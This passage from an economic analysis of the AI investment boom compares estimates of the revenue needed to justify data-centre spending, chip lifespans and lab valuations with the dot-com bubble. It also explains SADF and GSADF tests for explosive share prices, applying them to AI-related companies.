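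| Williams's comparison | $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030 | Varies by model | Varies by model | Additional AI sales of the companies doing the spending |

Much of the disagreement comes from how much building each estimate covers. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply that each dollar invested requires about 39 cents of yearly revenue. At that ratio, the $5.7 trillion in Bernstein and Cummings' forecast would require $2.2 trillion a year, just below the range in Williams's comparison. In Van Nieuwerburgh's central case, average yearly investment is about 32% of the revenue needed. Using that share instead of Bain's 25% would cut Bain's $6 trillion to about $4.7 trillion. The estimates of revenue needed per dollar of building are therefore fairly close, though this may be partly because they draw on similar forecasts and accounting conventions.

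The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* cites an older JPMorgan estimate that $5 trillion of infrastructure would need about $650 billion a year in revenue, which looks too low. If two-thirds of the $5 trillion buys equipment that lasts six years, about $560 billion of equipment wears out each year. That leaves under $100 billion for electricity, staff, buildings and any return on investment. Under Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, the same infrastructure needs about $2 trillion a year in revenue.

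The required revenue also keeps changing. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the requirement at $2 trillion a year by 2030 and the shortfall at $800 billion. A year later, the estimated shortfall was $4.2 trillion. AI revenue grew very quickly in that year, but planned spending also grew, and each of these estimates is in effect a multiple of planned spending. If revenue disappoints, companies can cancel projects, which lowers the requirement, but their shareholders would still lose money on whatever the companies had already built.

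### How long a chip earns money

Railway track can earn money for decades, but an AI chip lasts perhaps five or six years, and nobody has run this generation of chips long enough to be sure. If a cloud company spends $6 billion on chips and wants a 10% annual return, the chips must bring in $1.38 billion a year after running costs if they last six years, or $2.41 billion if they last three. For the whole US build-out, Van Nieuwerburgh finds that a three-year life raises the revenue needed from $3.55 trillion to $5.7 trillion a year.

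A chip can stop earning money long before it breaks. If a new chip does the same work with a third of the electricity, the owner of the old one has to charge less rent for it, and once the rent no longer covers the power bill, the old chip is worthless. Customers will still rent old chips while computing is scarce, but Van Nieuwerburgh warns that investors can learn little from today's shortage about prices after all the data centres now under construction have opened.

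The lifespan a company assumes for its chips changes its reported profit, as it did for Tarn, but doesn't change when the chips wear out. For a company with $60 billion of chips, assuming six years instead of three adds $10 billion a year to profit, or $250 billion to its valuation if investors pay 25 times profit. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against US housing before the 2008 crash, has accused large technology companies of inflating their profits this way. Real Investment Advice's *AI Bear Case* discusses his accusation. Discounted cash flow is less affected because it subtracts the price of the chips when the company pays it, but the analyst still has to guess when the company will need new ones.

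### Which sales count as AI revenue

*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025. Menlo Ventures counted $37 billion of US business spending on generative AI. AI vendors' disclosed run rates add up to $100–135 billion worldwide. The research firm IDC reported $307 billion for a broader group of AI products, and Gartner forecast $1,478 billion for all AI spending. The choice of figure can make the gap between spending and revenue look enormous or trivial.

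Bernstein and Cummings' two articles start from different estimates of current AI revenue. The multiples in the September article imply that the six companies will make about $180 billion from AI this year. The October article describes $2.4–3.0 trillion as five to six times current revenue "under the most general possible assumptions," which implies about $500 billion. Starting from the lower estimate, revenue has to grow 13 to 17 times to reach $2.4–3.0 trillion.

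The same money can also be counted as revenue twice. When a business pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for computing, Anthropic and Google both record sales, though only one outside customer has paid. Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, cites a Bloomberg figure of about $34 billion for Microsoft's AI revenue in its 2026 financial year, of which $24.1 billion came from OpenAI. About 70% of Microsoft's AI sales therefore depended on a customer that was losing money. Bernstein and Cummings include sales like these, and say the revenue needed in future would be even higher without them.

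The labs' valuations are much easier to justify than the build-out. On the worked example's assumptions, OpenAI would need about $220 billion of revenue in year five to justify its last valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic would need $387 billion of revenue, bringing the total to about $607 billion. If both labs spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing that year, as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026, they would pay their suppliers about $290 billion, roughly a tenth of the $2.4–3.0 trillion a year that the build-out needs. The hyperscalers would have to earn the rest from other customers and their own AI products. Both labs could therefore earn enough to justify their valuations while the companies that built their data centres lost money.

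### Cheap models, slower growth and smaller bills

Sceptics doubt that even the labs will earn the revenue their valuations require. Baker (2026), in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, argues that most AI will be too cheap to bring in that much. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. The most expensive American models cost up to $40 per million tokens of output. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and Baker thinks these can do nearly everything that customers want. One of them costs 47 cents per million tokens of output, or about 75 twenty-page papers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell cheap models too, but at 50 cents per million tokens, $500 billion of annual revenue would require selling a billion billion tokens a year.

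That is about 200 papers a day for each of a billion people, which does sound absurd. But papers are a poor unit for AI agents, which can read and write large amounts of text that no person sees. Baker also takes the general price ranges from an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot. The claim that almost nobody has a use for the best models is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's $17 billion of sales in one quarter, when cheap alternatives were already available. Baker's argument about the future is stronger. As open-weight models improve, they can take over work that now needs an expensive model. A lab can charge a high price only for what free models can't yet do, and it must keep paying for research to stay ahead. That suggests a margin closer to the 15% row of the margin table, even if sales hold up.

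Some customers are already trying to spend less. Bernstein and Cummings mention companies cutting back on AI spending and large firms, such as AT&T, switching more work to open-weight models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) describes Meta as going from encouraging heavy token use among its engineers to minimising it. Customers who spend less per task may automate more tasks, so their total spending need not fall. But Anthropic bills most customers by use, so such cuts can reduce its revenue within weeks.

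Baker also argues that growth has slowed sharply since the second quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, while the worked example with a 25% margin needs growth of only 42% a *year*, or about 9% a quarter. Growth can therefore slow a lot more without making the price wrong, as long as it then stops slowing. If the growth rate halved every quarter from now on, revenue would level off at about $105 billion a year, a little over a quarter of the revenue needed.

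Growth may already have been much slower within the third quarter. Epoch AI researchers You and Bye put Anthropic's reported run rate at $65 billion by the end of July. If that describes July's sales, the total for the quarter implies growth of only about 4% a month. Peck places the same run rate in the second quarter, which would make growth about 2% a month. The worked example needs 3%. These estimates are rough because Anthropic may not count sales in quite the same way for its run rate as for its accounts. One slow summer is also weak evidence about the next five years.

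### The case for the prices

According to You and Bye, technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year. But OpenAI's run rate tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, and Anthropic's more than tripled in one quarter. To justify a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would need to grow by about 41% a year from that level, again with a 25% margin. Growth this fast from such a large base is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show what the eventual margin will be.

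Falling computing costs could improve the margin. The economist Ed Yardeni, whose research the newsletter Memorandum summarises, thinks the investment looks much more affordable if revenue keeps growing quickly and computing keeps getting cheaper. Storm (2025) predicted that the cost of running models would rise faster than revenue, but at Anthropic, computing costs per dollar of revenue fell by about four-fifths between early 2025 and mid-2026. Still, a lab keeps the savings only if its rivals don't pass theirs on to customers. And if computing gets cheaper because chips improve, older chips lose value sooner. An investor who counts on rapidly falling costs should therefore be wary of also counting on a six-year chip life.

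The most optimistic estimates count all wages as potential revenue, on the grounds that AI can do paid work. DSHR's Blog's *Portents Of Doom* (2026) mocks SpaceX for putting its potential market at $28.5 trillion, not far below the yearly output of the US economy. A potential market includes everything customers might spend, with no allowance for competitors. Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, makes that allowance by varying how much of the value AI companies keep. To earn $2.5 trillion a year, they must replace work equal to 25 million jobs if each job is worth $100,000 and they keep all of it, or 250 million jobs if they keep a tenth. No customer would buy if it had to hand over the entire saving, so the true number lies between the two. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's $387 billion alone would require replacing work equal to 4 million to 39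 million jobs worldwide. AI can also earn money from work that nobody did before, which replaces no jobs.

Then there is the chance that AI becomes far more capable than it is now. Economics Online's *Real Options Theory* argues that ordinary discounted cash flow suits stable companies and that much of Anthropic's value lies in the possibility of future growth. A real option is the opportunity to expand if things go well, without having to if they don't. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a lab is worth $0.6 trillion today and a 20% chance that it is worth $5.1 trillion because much stronger AI is on the way. Its expected value is then:

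0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 5.1 = $1.5 trillion

So $1.5 trillion can be a fair price even though shareholders will most likely lose 60% of their money, and a later crash would not prove that the price was a bubble.

This argument has two limits. First, under the worked example's other assumptions, the $5.1 trillion outcome requires revenue to grow 81% a year, to $1.3 trillion in year five. Second, an option is valuable largely because its owner can choose not to exercise it. Anthropic has more than $400 billion in fixed computing commitments, which it must pay even if stronger AI doesn't arrive or arrives at several companies at once.

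*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) tries to infer how productive companies expect AI to become from how much they invest in it. Capital spending at the five companies it studies rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026 and an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. In the model, the optimal amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so companies would build this much only if they expected AI's productivity to rise by a factor of about 2.7. That increase alone adds about five percentage points to US economic growth between now and 2030. Further jumps of the same size, which the model gives a 50% chance in each of two years, could make AI as much as 39% of the economy. The calculation assumes that the companies are investing sensibly. If managers are overbuilding because they fear falling behind, the factor of 2.7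 partly reflects that fear.

### Why capability can run ahead of revenue

Much stronger AI would not automatically produce the revenue. Businesses take time to adopt a technology, and longer to reorganise around it. Bernstein and Cummings give the example of electricity, which supplied 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. In a blog post that Rogelberg (2026) reported in July, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, similarly complained that productivity gains from AI are arriving more slowly than investors expected. Anthropic's sales show that AI is spreading much faster than electric motors did. But even a three-year delay is serious, because the chips last six years and half that time would pass before the customers arrived.

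Competition can also pass the benefits to customers through lower prices. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran, in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, describes a huge potential market that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are pursuing, but says they have no settled way to charge for what they sell. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* cites a Stanford estimate that generative AI gives US consumers about $14 billion a month in benefits beyond what they pay, against about $11 billion a month in measured revenue. Suppliers can take the gains as well. In comments reported by Fortune (2026) in August, Slok warned that the most profitable part of the industry depends on the least profitable part continuing to raise money or increase its sales.

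Finally, some of the most impressive things AI can do have no direct buyer. A company will pay for a model to fix its software, but a lab that publishes a model's proof of an old conjecture can't charge mathematicians for using the theorem. The skills behind the proof may later help the lab sell models for engineering or programming, though it's hard to predict how much. But if shareholders raise their estimate of the chance of much stronger AI from 20% to 22% because of the proof, the lab in the option example gains $90 billion in value that day, before any of those sales.

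## The dot-com comparison and its limits

The closest precedent for the AI boom is the internet boom of the late 1990s, when investors paid very high prices for a technology that went on to succeed. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to 5,048 on 10 March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen 78%, to 1,114, and it did not regain its peak until 2015.

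### The boom in numbers

Internet shares rose much faster than the Nasdaq. Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, studied 400 internet companies, which as a group returned more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000. By then they made up 6% of the value of all US listed companies and a fifth of all share trading. They had lost the whole gain by the end of 2000.

Companies hurried to sell shares while prices were high. These counts leave out very small offerings and investment funds:

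| Year | US companies going public | Average first-day rise | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 283 | 22% | $34 billion |
| 1999 | 476 | 71% | $65 billion |
| 2000 | 380 | 56% | $65 billion |
| 2001 | 81 | 14% | $34 billion |
| 2002 | 66 | 9% | $22 billion |

Anthropic's 17% first-day rise would have been below average in any of the first three years. But its $93.5 billion public offering was larger than all the IPOs of 1999 combined, though about three-quarters as large after adjusting for inflation.

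Only about 14% of the technology companies that went public in 1999 and 2000 were profitable. With so few profits to compare with prices, Ofek and Richardson multiplied each internet company's revenue by the profit margin of similar older businesses and used the result in place of real earnings.

Established technology companies did make money in 2000. The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not* describes the technology companies that led the market that year as destroying capital in aggregate, but it also puts the sector at 50 times expected earnings and Cisco, which made equipment for internet networks, at 200 times earnings. A company needs earnings to have such a multiple. The whole US market was expensive too. The Shiller ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, reached 44 in 2000, the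 highest in 155 years of records. In the first half of 2026 it was 38 to 40, the second highest.

### Online shops and cable companies

One of the two bubbles that burst in the dot-com years was in online shops such as Pets.com. These companies sold shares, spent the money on winning customers and closed when it ran out. Their shareholders took most of the losses, and the shops left little that anyone else could use.

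Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet traffic they expected. When it didn't arrive fast enough, they couldn't repay their lenders. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, went bankrupt in July 2002 owing about $41 billion. A press report reposted as *This article is fascinating* lists Global Crossing, 360networks, XO Communications and several others among the casualties. Other companies later used the cable.

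AI could repeat either pattern. A lab's share price depends on profits expected far in the future, as an online shop's did, while the data centres are physical capacity that needs paying customers.

### Why pessimists did not bring prices down

Many investors in 1999 thought internet shares were far too expensive. Ofek and Richardson attribute the high prices to the difficulty of betting against them. Suppose half of all investors think a share is worth $20 and the other half think it is worth $80. If the pessimists can borrow shares and sell them, their selling pushes the price towards the middle. If they can't, they can only stay out of the market, and the optimists trade with each other at close to $80.

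Ofek and Richardson found several signs that internet shares were hard to borrow in February 2000. A borrower of shares leaves cash with the lender and earns interest on it, and lenders pay less interest when many people want to borrow the same shares. The rate averaged 4.3% for internet shares and 5.4% for others. Prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, were another sign. An investor can use options to build a position that pays the same as a share. Short sellers would normally close any gap between the two prices, but internet shares cost more than this substitute in 36% of cases, compared with 24% for other shares.

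Small investors also played an unusually large part in the dot-com boom. In March 2000, institutions held about 26% of the typical internet company, compared with 40% of the typical company elsewhere. On the first day after an IPO, the median internet share rose 125% when there were few of the large trades that institutions make, and 27% when there were many.

The best evidence concerns lock-ups, the agreements that stop founders, staff and early investors from selling for some months after an IPO. After a lock-up ended, internet shares fell by as much as 33% relative to the index over six months. Investors knew the dates in advance, so the end of a lock-up brought no news about profits, but it let a group of less enthusiastic owners sell. An unusually large number of lock-ups ended in the spring and second half of 2000, when the bubble burst.

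The cost of borrowing shares seems too small to explain much by itself, since losing one percentage point of interest would hardly deter someone confident of a crash. Fear of betting too early probably mattered more. Internet shares moved about twice as much from day to day as other shares, and a fund that bet against them at the start of 1999 could have gone bankrupt before they crashed.

For AI, this explanation fits some companies better than others. The Next Web cites a Deutsche Bank survey in which 57% of institutional investors named a crash in AI valuations as the greatest risk to markets. Pessimists can bet against Nvidia, but there is no public market for betting against OpenAI. Anthropic's public offering covered only about 6% of its shares, so most of its owners had not yet shown whether they would sell at the new price.

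### How uncertainty can justify a high price

*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) answers its title question with "Not necessarily." Its argument starts from the arithmetic result that uncertainty about a company's future growth makes its shares worth more.

If a share's payments grow at a steady rate for ever, its fundamental value is:

value = next year's payment / (required return − growth rate)

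Take a share that will pay $1 next year, and investors who require 10%.

- If growth will certainly be 5%, the share is worth 1/0.05 = $20.
- If growth will be 2%, it is worth 1/0.08 = $12.50.
- If growth will be 8%, it is worth 1/0.02 = $50.

An investor who thinks growth of 2% and 8% are equally likely should pay the average of $12.50 and $50, which is $31.25. Expected growth is still 5%, but the share is worth 56% more than the $20 it would be worth if 5% growth were certain, because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. If growth turns out to be 2%, the price falls by 60%, even though the investor was rational and wasn't counting on reselling to someone who would overpay.

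Pastor and Veronesi built a fuller version of this calculation to estimate how much uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's peak prices, and found the amount high but plausible. This result is weaker than it may sound because nobody recorded how uncertain investors were in 2000. Anyone who doubts that they were uncertain enough can call the unexplained part of the prices a bubble. The lock-ups are also hard to explain this way, because a date that everybody knows in advance shouldn't change what anyone believes about growth.

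In later work, Pastor and Veronesi added a reason why prices can fall even when the technology succeeds. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only its investors, who can spread that risk by owning other investments. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they require a higher return. In the example, if growth turns out to be 8% but the required return rises from 10% to 11%, the share is worth $33 instead of $50, and investors lose nearly all the gain from having been right about the technology.

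Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this work to AI and predicts that AI shares will become cheaper relative to earnings as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer. It does not predict when the boom will end or whether it will end badly. By the Capital Economics measure that Rogelberg reported, technology shares have become cheaper relative to earnings since the column appeared, but this would also happen if a bubble were slowly deflating.

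### How often steep rises end in crashes

The economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that bubbles exist, has challenged believers to show that they can predict the end of one. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) took up the challenge in *Bubbles for Fama*. They searched US data from 1928 to 2012 for every industry whose share prices had at least doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. They found 40 cases and defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

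Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed. On average, the 40 had neither risen nor fallen two years after Greenwood and colleagues first flagged them, so Fama is right that a steep rise alone does not predict poor returns, but it does predict a higher risk of a crash. The crash rate was 20% among industries that had beaten the market by 50% over two years, 53% among those that had beaten it by 100%, and 80% among those that had beaten it by 150%. In other countries, Greenwood and colleagues found 107 steep rises, 53 of which ended in crashes.

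Betting on those crashes would still have been difficult. Before crashing, the industries rose by another 30% on average, over about six months. Computer hardware, which met the test in March 1999, doubled again within a year and then lost all of that gain. Some industries never crashed. Software, for example, had doubled by August 1978 and more than doubled again in the following two years.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, companies had issued many new shares, the youngest companies' shares had risen most and the price rise had accelerated. In the US, industries with fast-growing sales crashed about as often as the rest, though sales growth had some predictive power abroad. This matters for AI because rapid sales growth is the best argument that the boom is sound.

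The forty cases are also not all independent, since the 21 crashes fall into about eight separate periods. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all crashed after the boom of 1928–29, and hardware, software and electronics all crashed after 2000.

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) extended the analysis to 2024 and repeated it on industry data from 1871 to 1938. Industry stock prices again stayed roughly flat, on average, after a boom. Like Greenwood and colleagues, Goetzmann and colleagues found that crashes were more frequent after booms, although they conclude that booms "do not reliably predict crashes." They add that large further gains are also more frequent, because booming industries are volatile.

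They also found 65 months in 232 years when the market as a whole had doubled over the previous three years. After 10 of those months the market lost the entire gain within five years, and after 7 it doubled again. Since the periods measured from neighbouring months overlap, these counts may reflect only one or two episodes, and Goetzmann and colleagues warn against calculating odds from them.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

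Telecom companies could borrow so much partly because investors believed a figure for internet traffic growth that had at first been roughly true. Traffic on the main US internet networks grew about 90-fold between December 1994 and December 1996, according to figures in Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. *Growth in the "New Economy"* likewise puts growth at 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, but only 100% a year in 1997 and 1998.

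People went on quoting the earlier rate. In a 1997 paper, the software company Inktomi wrote that traffic was doubling every 100 days, attributing the estimate to Mike O'Dell, chief scientist of the WorldCom-owned internet provider UUNet. The US Department of Commerce repeated the estimate in an April 1998 report, and its officials repeatedly cited it in speeches, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecom regulator, wrote in a book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In late 2000, James Crowe, head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so fibre supply could not possibly keep up.

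Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, used simple arithmetic to show that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. He points out in *Internet growth* that traffic doubling at that rate grows 16-fold in a year and nearly 17 million-fold in six. Starting from the known traffic of late 1994, each of the world's 500 million users would have been using 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000, when most of them had modems that could manage 28,000 at best.

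Internet traffic was actually growing by about 100% a year. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) gave that estimate in October 1998, 17 months before the Nasdaq peaked. Traffic grew about 16-fold in the four years from the end of 1997, whereas doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by about 25,000.

Over the same four years, companies laid enough cable to multiply the miles of long-distance fibre in the US by 5. Engineers also learned to send about 100 times as much data down each fibre, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Odlyzko estimates that total demand grew only 4-fold, because the internet was still a small part of what the networks carried. His figures for 1997 allow a check:

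| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth at end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size four years later (1997 total = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Private business lines | 45% | 40% | 1.7 |
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **4.0** |

If internet traffic had really doubled every 100 days, it alone would have needed about 2,500 times the capacity of the entire 1997 network, so even a 500-fold expansion would have left a severe shortage. Instead, by 2002 a single fibre could provide more than five times the capacity of the country's busiest internet route, between New York and Washington.

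Odlyzko blames the glut largely on unrealistic expectations formed in wilful ignorance of the data. But judging by his own figures, technical progress contributed as much. Fibre mileage grew fivefold and demand fourfold, so capacity would have only slightly exceeded demand if each fibre had still carried what it did in 1997. AI companies' own engineers could create a similar glut by making models or chips more efficient, which lets existing data centres do more work.

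### Who knew the claim was false

UUNet's managers may have been misunderstood. In *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) explains that O'Dell and UUNet's head, John Sidgmore, were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNet's own network. At a conference in 1998, an engineer asked Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either of them noticing. O'Dell overstated even the growth in capacity, telling an audience in May 2000 that UUNet's network grew tenfold a year when O'Dell's own slides showed sevenfold growth. But UUNet's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, did make the false claim in September 2000, saying that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years.

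Odlyzko also asked engineers on the list what they had believed at the time. Most of those at large networks had known by the late 1990s that the figure was wrong but didn't say so publicly. Genuity, a big provider, didn't correct it because investors might conclude that the company was growing more slowly than its rivals. Other engineers didn't want to embarrass a colleague, or found the number useful when they asked their own managers for money. AT&T staff had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. When Odlyzko showed them that it only doubled, many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold and the correction meant the company was gaining on its rivals. Odlyzko compares this with another false belief of the time, that data networks were usually congested. Engineers found that belief useful when they wanted upgrades, and Odlyzko wrote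 that "few people were lying, but many had incentives to maintain delusions" among top managers.

An accurate public estimate therefore did little to displace a more exciting one that suited nearly everybody who could have corrected it. Investors in AI could similarly confuse capacity with demand. A lab's compute commitments show how much capacity it has ordered, but an investor can easily mistake them for evidence of how much customers will buy.

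### AI in 2026 beside the internet in 2000

| | Around 2000 | AI in 2026 | AI looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' profits | Cisco profitable, at 200 times earnings | Nvidia earned over $120 billion in a year, at about 41 times expected earnings | Safer |
| Revenue growth | Little revenue at most internet companies | Anthropic's quarterly revenue up 12-fold in a year | Safer |
| Source of funds | Share sales and loans to young companies | Largely the cash of established companies, with growing use of outside money | Safer, but becoming less so |
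| Debt | Telecom builders had little other income to repay it | Hyperscalers have other income; many smaller builders do not | Safer at the centre, exposed at the edges |
| Life of the assets | Decades for fibre | Five or six years for chips | More exposed |
| Concentration | Ten largest companies were 27% of the S&P 500 share index | 36–40% | More exposed |
| Use of capacity | Huge glut by 2001 | Shortage | Safer for now |

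The comparison of profits slightly favours Nvidia over Cisco. Nvidia's multiple uses the profit that analysts expect next year, which for a growing company is higher than last year's, so the shares look cheaper. A larger worry is that Cisco's profits were real too, yet its sales fell when its telecom customers ran out of the borrowed money they had been spending.

Funding is the strongest reason to expect a milder outcome. The Next Web puts the combined free cash flow of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at $350 billion in their most recent financial years. No telecom builder had anything comparable. The hyperscalers also use much of what they build, so they can judge demand better than a company laying cable for unknown customers. But their spending has risen steeply since then, and the neoclouds and data-centre landlords look much more like the telecom builders.

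The AI boom compares clearly worse with the dot-com boom on how long its assets last. Someone who bought a bankrupt company's fibre in 2002 could wait ten years for traffic to catch up. Today's chips would be worn out or obsolete after ten years, and a loan can outlast the chips that secure it. One advantage of this short life is that a glut of chips would clear in a few years even if some of them never found customers. That would help the companies that build next, but not those that own the surplus.

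Concentration affects people who never chose to invest in AI, because ordinary index funds now have over a third of their money in ten companies. Orders are concentrated too. Oracle reports $553 billion of contracted future revenue, and OpenAI is the main tenant of its largest project. If OpenAI could not pay, many of the other companies in the table would be affected immediately.

Today's shortage of computing is real, and Anthropic has paid high prices for short-term capacity because of it. The internet also had a real shortage during the dot-com boom. Engineers cited by Odlyzko recalled that traffic growth slowed in 1997 partly because manufacturers and phone companies couldn't supply equipment and lines fast enough. Builders added a burst of new capacity in 1997 and 1998, which made claims of endless demand more believable. Within four years the shortage had become a glut, so today's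 shortage is poor evidence of demand for data centres that open in 2029.

### Success for the internet, losses for its shareholders

Internet traffic in the US roughly doubled again in 2002, the year WorldCom went bankrupt and the Nasdaq hit bottom. Search, online shopping and cloud computing later became central to the economy, as Wang and Chen note. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between 1999 and 2001, but the company later grew into one of the world's largest. Most internet companies of that time never recovered. Even an investor who foresaw everything the internet would do could have lost most of their money by paying too much or picking the wrong company.

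The dot-com crash shows that a technology's success doesn't necessarily protect its early investors, but we can't estimate the odds of an AI share crash from one episode. The 40 run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues studied are a better guide, though they cover listed industries with at least ten companies and two years of share prices. By early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for about two weeks, and OpenAI was still private.

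The past is an even worse guide to timing. The economist Robert Shiller warned that US shares were too expensive in December 1996, when the Nasdaq stood near 1,300. An investor who sold on that warning would have watched the index almost quadruple over about the next three years, and could have bought back in for less than the selling price in October 2002.

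## Statistical tests for a bubble in AI share prices

Shiller's early warning came from comparing share prices with earnings, but many economists now use tests that need only the prices. These tests detect prices that rise faster and faster, because a bubble has to grow that way when investors hold shares to resell them.

### What makes a price explosive

The tests start from a simple regression, which Skrobotov (2022), in *Testing for explosive bubbles*, sets out as:

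today's price = μ + ρ × yesterday's price + surprise

If ρ is below 1, the price tends to return to its average. If ρ equals 1, the price follows a random walk, and past prices don't help predict the next change. If ρ is above 1, the price is explosive, and each move away from the starting level tends to lead to a larger one.

Consider again the share that pays $5 a year, is worth $50 and trades at $60. Its $10 bubble must grow by 10% a year, so the price goes from $60 to $61, $62.10 and $63.31. Each price is 1.1 times the last one, minus $5, so ρ is 1.1. Without the bubble, the price would stay at $50. Real dividends are less steady, but economists usually assume that they wander with a ρ of 1, and then a ρ above 1 in the price points to a bubble. (A share price that simply grew by 10% a year would also have a ρ of 1.1, so researchers often use the logarithm of the price, which turns steady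 growth into a straight line.)

### How SADF and GSADF search for a bubble

A regression over the whole period can miss a bubble that ended in a crash, because a price that shot up and then collapsed may look like one that drifts back to its average. The econometrician Peter Phillips and several colleagues therefore developed tests that repeat the regression over many shorter periods.

Suppose a share has these prices over eight months: $20, $22, $19, $20, $22, $25, $31, $24. The tests work as follows:

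1. Choose a minimum window, here five months.
2. Run the regression on months 1 to 5 and divide (ρ − 1) by its standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is.
3. Extend the window by one month at a time, always starting in month 1. The largest result is the SADF statistic (supremum augmented Dickey–Fuller).
4. Repeat this from every later starting month that leaves a long enough window. The largest result of all is the GSADF statistic, where the G stands for "generalised".
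5. Compare it with a critical value. The largest of many results will often be high by luck, so researchers run the same search on thousands of simulated prices with no bubble and find the value that only 5% of them exceed.

| Last month of window | Result starting in month 1 | Largest result from any start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 7 | **1.0 (SADF)** | **10.8 (GSADF)** |
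| 8 | −1.5 | −1.3 |

ρ is 0.43 over all eight months but 1.81 from month 3 to month 7. SADF misses most of this explosive growth because its windows all start in month 1 and so include the early fall from $22 to $19.

The right-hand column also gives the episode's dates. An episode starts when the result first rises above the critical value and ends when it drops back below. If the critical value were 5, this episode would start in month 7 and end in month 8. (Eight prices are far too few for a real test.) The price had been rising since month 3, so the test may not detect a bubble until well after it begins. Skrobotov also notes that GSADF sometimes flags a crisis instead of a bubble.

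### Which AI-related shares have been explosive

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied the GSADF method to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. They found bubbles in the index and all seven companies' share prices between January 2017 and January 2025. From December 2022 onwards, they found bubbles in all of these except Apple.

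A test that finds bubbles nearly everywhere may be too sensitive. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble? Robust Date-Stamping for Periods of Exuberance*, suspect that changing volatility is the cause. The standard tests assume that unexpected daily price moves stay about the same size, but AI shares have calm and volatile periods, and a few big rises in a volatile period can look like a bubble. Sarkar and Wells therefore set their critical values using simulated prices whose volatility changes over time. They also use separate thresholds for the start and end of an episode, and count a start only if the test result stays above the threshold for two months.

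They applied this version to daily prices from 2018 to 2026 for the Magnificent Seven and five companies that supply chips, chip-making machines or AI software. For 2022–2026, an older SADF-type test classified 11 of the 12 companies as explosive, while the corrected test classified six. The episodes were:

| Company | Explosive episode |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
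| TSMC, which manufactures chips | From September 2025, continuing when the data ended |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, continuing when the data ended |
| Micron, which makes memory chips | From October 2025, continuing when the data ended |
| Meta, Palantir, Broadcom, ASML | Short or weak episodes |
| Microsoft, Apple, Amazon | No sustained episode |

One study found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq as a whole between 2020 and 2026, although Basele and colleagues had found one in an overlapping period.

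The dates are approximate. Two charts in the same paper put Nvidia's episode between January and August 2024. An episode can also end without a crash. Nvidia's shares reached a new high of about $147 in November 2024, after its episode had supposedly collapsed. The method allows only one episode per company, so it could not have found a second one at Nvidia.

The threshold is also fairly lenient. About one company in ten would pass it by chance, so one of the six positive results could easily be false. When Sarkar and Wells estimated ρ for the whole of 2022–2026, only Micron's 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 1. They also chose the twelve companies partly for their size in March 2026, which favours shares that had already risen a lot.

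Sarkar and Wells regard Nvidia's dates as support for their method because the episode began after surprisingly good earnings in November 2023. But the price could also rise sharply after good earnings if investors were responding sensibly to higher profits.

### Judging each layer of the industry separately

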